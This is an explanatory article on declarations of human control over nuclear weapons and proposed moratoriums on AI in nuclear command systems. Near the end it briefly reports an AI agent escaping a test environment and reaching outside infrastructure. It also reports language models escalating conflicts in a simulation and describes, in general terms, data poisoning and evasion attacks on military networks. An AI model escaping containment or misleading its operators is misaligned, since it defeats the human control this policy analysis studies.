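# Unilateral Pledges of Restraint in Military AI and the Proposed Moratorium on AI in Nuclear Command Systems

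## Nuclear command systems, AI and declared restraint

A unilateral declaration of restraint is a state's public commitment, made without a negotiated agreement, to refrain from some military activity. In military AI, the most discussed proposal of this kind is a moratorium on using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 covers the people, sensors, procedures and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. No nuclear-armed state has publicly declared such a moratorium. Several have made a narrower pledge that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves them free to use AI almost everywhere else in the system.

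More is public about the American system than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. Governments classify most of the details, as Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, and each builds its system around its own forces and doctrine. The American sequence is therefore only a rough guide to the Russian or Chinese one.

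Every nuclear command system has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always be ready when the legitimate authority orders their use, and must never go off without that order. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's conclusion that no organisation can fully satisfy both.

### From detection to launch

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later argued for changes in US nuclear posture, describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to an incoming Russian missile. The times are one analyst's estimates, but they show the order of events and how little spare time there is between them.

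About a minute after a missile launches, an infrared satellite detects its hot exhaust. The data go at once to several warning centres. The two most important are NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, their teams must rate their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat as none, medium or high.

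Attack assessment is supposed to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor shows up as a disagreement with the other. The timing weakens this safeguard because, on Blair's schedule, ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, after the president has heard a first briefing based on satellite data.

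That briefing takes place in an emergency conference. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes and dial in whichever senior advisers they can reach. The STRATCOM commander then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their likely casualties, and to recommend a response. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and real incidents, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the STRATCOM commander.

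In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council policy of 1948, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024. The president may consult anyone or no one, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A military aide carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. With more time, the president could ask STRATCOM to draw up a new one. Blair estimates that the president would have at most seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on launch authority, reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

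To give the order, the president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit", and officers in the Pentagon's war room check them. The war room then sends a very short message to the submarines, land-based missile crews and bombers. The message contains the launch time, the chosen plan and two sets of codes, one to unlock the weapons and one to prove that the order is genuine. Relay aircraft can pass orders to submarines, and airborne command posts exist in case an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

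The crews check the authentication codes against codes they already hold. Land-based crews then set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, enabling a missile is separate from launching it, which requires a two-person crew to cast a "launch vote". At one Cold War site, the two launch switches were twelve feet apart so that no single officer could turn both keys. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* adds that a second vote had to come from another launch centre or from an aircraft. On Blair's schedule, the land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads explode on US soil a few minutes later.

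The time available for this sequence depends on the missile's flight time. An intercontinental missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast might take 15 minutes, and on Blair's schedule it would land while the president was still deliberating.

Launch on warning means firing missiles based on sensor data, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The aim is to use the missiles and the command system before an attack can destroy them, which is why detection, decision and launch have to fit into so few minutes. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The US capability rests largely on submarines that might survive a first strike and bombers that can leave their bases early. A president who trusts it can wait for better information. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*,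 wanted Washington to give up launch on warning altogether and build a command system that could endure an attack. Others argue that a president with both prompt and delayed options deters an attacker better, a case the Congressional Research Service also sets out.

### Existing automation and the kinds of AI

Machines already do much of the work in nuclear command systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people judging what they mean. Horowitz and colleagues list other automated functions, including communication rockets that transmit launch codes to silos and the rapid retargeting of missiles. According to Saltini, militaries used early forms of AI during the Cold War to plan the logistics of launch orders and to target and guide missiles.

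Nearly all of that is rule-based software. Programmers write instructions of the form "if this reading, then that response", and the program follows them. It is dependable in situations its designers foresaw and can be inspected line by line, but it does badly when something new happens.

A trained neural network, by contrast, does not follow rules written by people. Engineers show it large numbers of examples, and it adjusts millions or billions of internal values until its outputs fit them. Such a network might pick out missile launchers in satellite images or flag odd patterns in warning data. Its designers often cannot explain a particular output, its accuracy can fall when conditions differ from the training examples, and an adversary can fool it with small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control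 and Communications (NC3)* (2023) adds that engineers would have to train these networks largely on simulated data, because real examples of nuclear conflict barely exist.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks too, but they generate text and can attempt almost any task described in words. In NC3, a language model might summarise intelligence reports or draft response options. It can also produce false statements that sound fluent and confident. It is unclear from public sources whether any state uses one in NC3.

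Saltini insists on a firm distinction between rule-based software and newer methods because their risks differ so much. The distinction also affects what a pledge would require. A widely used American definition of AI covers any computer system that performs tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. Under that definition, a state that promised to keep AI out of NC3 would have to remove warning software it has relied on for decades. If AI meant only neural networks, the same promise would mostly govern equipment the state has yet to buy.

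### Where AI could enter

In February 2025 an American think tank brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes to review NC3 function by function. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records how they sorted the possible uses of AI.

| Function | What AI might do | View at the workshop |
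|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and force management | Predict faults, organise repairs and supplies | Little risk, probable benefit |
| Early warning | Merge data from many sensors | Low stakes with rule-based software |
| Intelligence | Combine satellite, sensor and human reports | More worrying if generative AI is used |
| Transmission of orders | Verify senders and signals, keep links working under disruption | More worrying if generative AI is used |
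| Planning of options | Help to build the menu of war plans | Higher risk |
| Decision support | Predict an adversary's behaviour, inform the choice of response | Higher risk |

The rating for early warning is contested. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a later policy memo from the same organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, groups early warning with decision support as a use with much higher stakes. The two judgments are compatible because they concern different software. The workshop rated the rule-based programs that already merge sensor data, whereas the memo is about newer systems that can invent content or learn from tampered training data.

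Cyber defence is another entry point for AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 as an area of continuing progress, although they think nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, operational planning and office work. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, which also slows adoption. Participants in the 2025 workshop saw this as a chance to decide what to allow before the replacements arrive.

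AI is attractive in the functions nearest the president because software that sorts sensor data faster might leave more of the half hour for thought. The workshop participants were divided, and some expected faster analysis to push leaders into faster decisions. The group also noted that a government can gain decision time in other ways, which may be more or less risky than using AI. One such way would be to give up launch on warning, as Blair proposed.

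### Human in, on and out of the loop

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons rely heavily on the image of a loop. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take the critical action until a person authorises it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts unsupervised, at least for a time. The nuclear system usually cited for this last arrangement is Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system that the Soviet Union reportedly built.

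These terms describe who holds formal authority, but a person can hold that authority without exercising much judgement. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews were in the loop and had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar, as Horowitz and colleagues recount. An operator who approves whatever the system proposes is formally in the loop but in practice closer to being on the loop.

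The phrase also does not specify which actions count as critical. For example, a president may authorise every launch while software alone selects which sensor readings reach the conference.

### What a state can declare, and how

A treaty is a legally binding agreement negotiated between states, often with agreed inspections. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes measures such as crisis hotlines and notifications of missile launches as less formal than arms control. In a joint statement, two or more governments announce the same commitment together, generally without legal force, as the United States and China did in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.

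A government can issue a unilateral declaration in an afternoon and withdraw it about as quickly. Unlike an unannounced policy, a declaration is public. A defence ministry might quietly forbid neural networks in its warning centres and keep to the rule for years, but rivals who do not know about the rule cannot be reassured by it or match it.

Four features describe any such pledge. *Scope* is what the state gives up, which it can define by function, type of software or how much the machine may do unsupervised. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, lists separate options for banning the most dangerous uses (such as automated retaliation), strictly regulating early warning and decision support, and requiring humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Duration* is how long the pledge lasts, whether for a fixed term, until a stated event or indefinitely. *Conditions* are what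 the pledge depends on, most often a rival doing the same. *Means of checking* are the ways outsiders can tell whether the state is keeping its word, from inspections to nothing at all. A pledge that nobody can check may still be useful. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the institute quotes, argued that joint promises of human control could be stabilising even without verification.

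Suppose STRATCOM wants to install a neural network that reads satellite and radar data and estimates for warning officers how likely it is that an attack is real. A human-control pledge would allow this, because the officers would still report to the president, who would still decide whether to launch. A five-year moratorium on neural networks in NC3 would forbid it, however many people stood between the network and the launch order. Once the moratorium expired, though, it would not stop the United States from automating the launch decision itself, which a human-control pledge with no end date would still forbid.

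## What governments have declared so far

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. None of their statements amounts to a moratorium, and a few are not even pledges to keep human control.

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Governments then made statements in their own words. Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a compilation that the Washington advocacy group last reviewed in July 2026. The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every few years to review it.

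| Declaration | Key wording | Status | Left open for decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy | Any use, if political leaders control the weapons |
| US-British-French working paper, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint political commitment | AI may assist if people control the critical steps |
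| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same critical actions | Policy of the Biden administration | AI may assist if a person authorises the critical steps |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation by two leaders | Everything before the decision |
| Section 1638, US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a US statute | Everything before the president decides |
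| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | National policy | No stated limit on software that advises |
| Indian statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | National statement | AI may inform any of those decisions |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" | National report, Trump administration | AI may assist if a person remains in the process |
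| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | National report | AI may contribute if it does not decide |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 working paper | National report | As in the working paper |
| Pakistani statement to the UN, after a resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Support for a principle | Everything before the decision |

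### Deciding, informing and executing

The narrowest pledges cover only the final decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In Bruce Blair's timeline of an attack on the United States, the president has at most seven minutes to make that decision. The wording of the pledge does not cover the steps before it, from the first satellite detection to the STRATCOM commander's recommendation.

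In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for the 2022 NPT conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing a president involves the sensor data, the officers' confidence rating, the briefing and the list of possible responses. Executing the decision involves the launch message and the crews' launch votes.

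If the neural network from the STRATCOM example rated the threat and opened the emergency conference without an officer, the Biden-Xi statement would permit it, because the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The three-power pledge would forbid it on any natural reading, because the threat rating is critical to informing that decision. Both would permit a network whose ratings an officer had to confirm, even if officers in practice confirmed every one. The three governments did not define "critical" or state how much human involvement is enough, and automation bias can reduce an officer's involvement to pressing a button.

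The working paper does not mention AI. Its clause on human control would apply equally to older automation, and the three governments called it "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not claiming to give anything up. In the same paper they committed to a moratorium on nuclear test explosions and urged other states to join voluntary moratoriums on making fissile material for weapons, but they proposed no moratorium for software. The conference ended without an agreed document, so the clause remained a commitment by three governments rather than by the treaty's members as a whole.

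A few weeks earlier, Britain had separately promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and had encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. The wording openly allows for AI in those systems. It protects political leaders' authority over the weapons but does not cover how those leaders get their information, so the working paper commits Britain to more than its own strategy does.

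The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. A 2012 Pentagon definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. It gives little help in deciding what it means for a human to be in the loop when software ranks warning data or drafts a recommendation, because neither task involves authorising a target.

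The Trump administration repeated the pledge in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, but added "in all cases" and left out "all actions critical to". A strict reader could conclude that the pledge now requires a person somewhere in the process, rather than at every critical step as in 2022, but the change may only have been meant to shorten the text. The pledge survived a change of president, which is some evidence that it reflects more than one administration's preferences.

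Congress also made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Unlike a posture review, which a new administration can replace, the statute can be repealed only by Congress. It is the American commitment with the firmest legal footing, but it is also among the narrowest, because the clause on human action covers only the execution of a decision. An AI system could write the president's list of options without violating that clause.

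### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

In its 2026 report, according to an unofficial translation, Russia says it already ensures that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes a further line in which Moscow calls this approach "an immutable constant" amid technological progress. Software may still contribute a good deal even if human judgement is decisive.

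Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements. In comments on a 2024 UN resolution about military AI, it accepted human control over weapons as an important constraint but objected that international law does not clearly define these terms. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) expected Russia to push back against a joint nuclear pledge because it champions nuclear systems in which the extent of human control is unclear. Perimeter, Russia's semi-automated retaliation system, is the obvious test of whether Russia accepts human control in practice, but the details needed to judge this are secret.

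China's most specific commitment remains Xi's affirmation with Biden. The white paper on arms control that Beijing published a year later uses broader language about military systems. It calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is weaker than control, because a leader can accept responsibility for something an automated system has already done. The passage on weapons systems also does not obviously apply to software that only advises.

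India's wording varied during 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions "regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. Read literally, that might include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads. In October the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN meeting that India espouses the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari's statement used "should" instead of "would remain" and covered only the use of nuclear weapons. He also said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but he announced no limit on it.

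In its statement, Pakistan endorses the commitments some other states have made to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, and urges all nuclear-weapon states to support the principle. Pakistan went further when it endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" formula almost word for word. The United States, Britain and France also endorsed the Blueprint.

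Israel and North Korea are not known to have made comparable declarations, and neither is among the states whose statements the Arms Control Association collected. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a public promise about how it controls them would be awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces instead provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, although "automatic" could mean that officers would act on standing orders, not that a machine would launch the strike.

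### The clause dropped from the Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States tried to turn its own pledge into a wider norm by publishing a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles. Under the draft, states "should maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. No other country publicly signed it.

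The United States released a revised version in November 2023 that omitted the nuclear clause and eventually drew more than 50 signatories. According to Depp, many countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to sign a text that set rules for such weapons, because they thought it would make the weapons seem legitimate. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the United States was backing away from human control, which its posture review still required. But it left the most widely signed American text on military AI without any provision on nuclear command.

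Depp proposed taking the clause to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which already met regularly to discuss disarmament. The five have not made a joint pledge since. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says that diplomacy on the Political Declaration stalled under the second Trump administration, and that the United States, Russia and China do not support the series of summits that produced the Seoul Blueprint. The 2026 NPT conference, like the one before it, ended without consensus, so the human-control statements in the national reports remain separate texts with different wording.

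### General Assembly resolution 80/23

The broadest international text on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a UN General Assembly resolution that comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons. Mexico proposed it in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the dangers of AI in NC3.

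The resolution has four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done. The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), runs as follows:

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
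2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and affirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also invites them to report on these measures voluntarily, without prejudice to their national security.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures through existing disarmament forums.
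4. It places the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in 2026.

The first paragraph applies to the systems themselves, so it covers warning and communications as well as the president's decision. The resolution is not a moratorium, because governments could comply with it fully and still put AI throughout NC3, provided people kept control and oversight. The second paragraph is written on the assumption that some will. Its main requirement for those governments is in the word "operationalizing", which means that a policy would have to explain which steps need a person and what that person must be able to do. None of the declarations in the table includes such an explanation.

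In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Biden-Xi affirmation and the French and British commitment on "informing and executing", and urged other states to make similar explicit declarations. It also raised concerns about shortened response times, hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) and automation bias. The resolution is not legally binding.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Four of the six nuclear-armed opponents have issued statements in favour of human control, so their votes cannot be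 taken as a rejection of it. They objected to other features of the text, including its omission of the benefits AI might bring to NC3. Though willing to describe their own practice, they did not accept the Assembly's wording of it.

The First Committee returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction, a category that normally includes chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). It is unconfirmed whether the committee adopted a follow-up to resolution 80/23, and by what vote. A plenary vote would probably come in December, because the Assembly was due to act early that month on a Japanese disarmament text from the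 same committee, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*.

### Statements on other military AI

The main American rule outside the nuclear field is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every strike. Because it is an internal directive, the department can rewrite it on its own authority. Kimball reports that the second Trump administration is trying to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons.

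China favours some bans on the use of autonomous weapons but no limits on developing them, according to *Armas que deciden*, an opinion column in the Mexican newspaper *Excélsior* (López-Portillo, 2026). Such a pledge would do little to restrict a state in peacetime, since it could still build and test the weapons it had promised not to use. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for further work towards an instrument on autonomous weapons. China abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the six states that voted against.

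The same four nuclear-armed states opposed a separate resolution that day on military AI in general, which 167 countries supported. Britain and France had voted against the nuclear resolution but opposed neither of the other two, so their objection in December 2025 was evidently only to what the Assembly had written about nuclear command.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. At a UN conference in November 2026, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report published by América TeVé as *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. Decisions in the talks require consensus, so any country can block an outcome.

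### Declarations and current practice

In written testimony to Congress in March 2026, STRATCOM commander Richard Correll described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and said they help analyse and interpret vast streams of data. He linked this to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce. In October 2024, his predecessor said that advanced AI and data analytics give the United States "decision advantage", improve deterrence, and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more closely. Kimball quotes both men as evidence that adoption is outpacing regulation.

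The testimony establishes only that the command responsible for American nuclear forces regards AI as part of its ordinary work. Correll's sentence does not identify the systems, and a headquarters can use machine learning to sort intelligence or manage maintenance without using a neural network in the warning chain. The testimony is compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon. Even less is public about adoption in the other eight nuclear-armed states.

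The American pledges, as worded, do not rule out such use, because software that interprets data for officers still leaves people in the process of informing the president. A moratorium on all AI at STRATCOM, by contrast, would require the command to remove tools it already uses. If the moratorium covered only NC3, somebody would have to determine which of those tools belong to NC3. Kimball notes that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would make this harder to determine.

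As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue could provide a forum for such discussions, but it is unclear whether nuclear command is on the agenda. The incident channel could carry a warning about a faulty military system, but only if both governments agreed to include such systems.

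## The case for a moratorium on AI in nuclear command systems

In 2023 Alice Saltini, then research coordinator at the European Leadership Network, an NGO that works on defence and security, made the fullest case for a pause. In a commentary, Saltini imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029. For four years the United States has used a neural network trained on simulated data to detect missile launches, and it has never misjudged a test launch. Then it reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator reviews the warning but has no time to check it against anything else, and Washington decides to strike back. There was no barrage, and nobody can later establish why the network erred.

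People make every decision in this scenario, so the United States would have kept a promise of human control. Saltini concludes that states should keep such networks out of critical systems until engineers solve the underlying problems.

### What each proposal would suspend

Saltini's commentary, written before a 2023 preparatory meeting for the NPT conference, covers neural networks in general. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report published that November with some funding from the US State Department, focuses on the most advanced models.

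Two other groups want permanent limits. The Arms Control Association calls its limits "firebreaks", barriers to stop an AI error from leading to a launch. The Future of Life Institute published advice to the US government in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023). It also proposed rules for the five NPT nuclear-weapon states in its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which followed three years of meetings among experts from those countries.

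| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini, commentary | Adding neural networks to critical NC3 systems | Until they are "fully explainable" and their limitations solved (she also gives looser conditions) | Joint: ideally all nine nuclear-armed states, starting with talks among the five |
| Saltini, report | Adding large language models and other cutting-edge networks to the riskiest NC3 functions | Until they are "entirely interpretable" and their risks solved | Joint: the five |
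| Chaudhry and Klein | AI in the highest-risk military decisions, by prohibition or "extremely stringent constraints" | No end date | Unilateral: the United States |
| Future of Life Institute, framework | AI replacing human judgement; any connection between the launch command and warning or decision-support systems | No end date | Joint: the five, with voluntary national audits |
| Kimball, firebreaks | Any physical connection between warning AI and launch authority; AI selection of nuclear targets | No end date | Joint: nuclear-armed states, by coordinated action or binding agreement |

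None of these is a unilateral moratorium. That idea combines Saltini's pause with Chaudhry and Klein's view that Washington should act without waiting for others.

The most prominent recent appeal is also for joint action. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that an assembly of laureates and other experts in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Such a treaty would presumably permit careful integration. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin replies that a treaty will take time. He wants nuclear-armed states to begin with reviews of their own safeguards and with bilateral crisis protocols.

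The proposals differ on the STRATCOM example, the neural network that would rate possible attacks for warning officers. Saltini's commentary would exclude it. Kimball's firebreaks would allow it if it had no physical connection to launch authority. The Future of Life Institute would allow it if the officers also had another source to compare it with. Chaudhry and Klein want people to understand the criteria used by any system in NC3, which would rule out an opaque network.

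The risk scale in Saltini's November report rates the impact of sensor analysis as moderate, advice on courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. The scale also accounts for a model's opacity, reliability and autonomy, but Saltini leaves the scoring for others to work out, so it is not yet settled which uses of AI the moratorium would cover.

The firebreaks are also unfinished. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley to draw up a full list of possible measures, test them for the American system in exercises, and then consider whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

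### How a neural network could fail

The argument for a moratorium starts from a shortage of data. States have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, both times in 1945, and Chaudhry and Klein argue that AI is therefore more likely to err in nuclear command than in most other fields. Satellites observe missile launches in tests and conventional wars, but engineers lack data on a large nuclear attack and have few examples of the harmless events that might resemble one. A neural network trained on simulated data to fill these gaps also learns any mistaken assumptions in the simulation.

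The perfect record in Saltini's story is weak evidence because it covers only test launches. The Future of Life Institute notes that a network given unfamiliar input keeps working but may produce results that nobody can predict or explain. It usually does not signal a fault. Newer models may generalise better from limited data, but engineers in 2026 have no more examples of nuclear attack than they had in 2023.

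Opacity makes such errors hard to find in advance because engineers cannot directly see which feature of the data produced a warning. In her 2023 report, Saltini wrote that research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, had achieved little for deep learning. By February 2025, she called one branch of this research promising but wrote that no technique could make a large model interpretable without some loss of performance.

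Understanding a model does not always require sacrificing performance. Engineers may lose some performance if they build a simpler model that people can follow, but they can study a finished network without changing it. So far, however, such studies have explained only parts of large models. Clarke reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

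Language models hallucinate because they produce likely sequences of words, and a likely sentence can be false. Networks that classify images or sensor readings make comparable mistakes. Saltini's examples are mistaking an atmospheric effect for incoming missiles and mistaking incoming missiles for a meteor.

This part of the case is the most likely to be out of date, because error rates from the chatbots of 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Kimball repeated the charge in July 2026, but he cites an article from September 2025 and gives no test results. None of the proponents gives an error rate for a current model on warning data, so the size of the risk today is uncertain. Even a much lower error rate might be too high where one mistake could contribute to a nuclear launch.

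An adversary could also cause errors deliberately. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples so that the network learns a false pattern. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to the trained network, for instance by disguising a launcher so that the software misses it but a person would not. Saltini wrote in 2023 that a single tampered data point could compromise a system, which is an extreme case. Poisoning is probably harder when the training data are classified sensor records than when they are public text. Saltini still considered the available defences inadequate in 2025, and Kimball listed poisoning as a danger in 2026.

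Saltini's 2025 brief adds the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its users want. As evidence, she cites a January 2024 simulation in which five language models tended to escalate conflicts, but she accepts that developers could probably train models not to do this by default.

More recent evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026 Gryazin cited a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He argues that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that technical barriers must keep it away from data and functions outside its role. He does not claim that such an agent could get into a nuclear command system. His argument supports firebreaks more directly than it supports a pause.

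### Why a human check might miss the error

The case for a pause is stronger if warning officers would not reliably catch these mistakes. Chaudhry and Klein doubt that they would, because missiles arrive within minutes and an opaque system gives officers no reasoning to check. They also say studies suggest that people are unlikely to contradict a machine that reports a launch. Their source is a BBC News article about trust in machines, which is weak support for a claim about trained warning crews.

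Saltini's own evidence is mixed. In crisis exercises with specialists from the five nuclear-weapon states, younger participants in particular tended to trust the AI's output, but many participants preferred traditional systems. Participants also seemed more willing to accept the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed. If so, the software would make a leader more confident without providing an independent check.

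AI could also weaken the safeguard of using two kinds of sensor, because a network that combines their data into one estimate might hide a disagreement between them. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that integrating AI across the system may create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. Participants in Saltini's exercises wanted a separate warning system that did not depend on the same AI data.

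### Competition and the cost of waiting

A formal moratorium is needed because governments are unlikely to wait for the technology to mature. Saltini found that all five nuclear-weapon states feared a rival would be first to put advanced AI into its military systems, and she expects this fear to push them into using unverified systems. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a similar tension in China, which is pursuing capabilities like those of the United States even though experts there warn that AI could weaken deterrence and intensify arms races.

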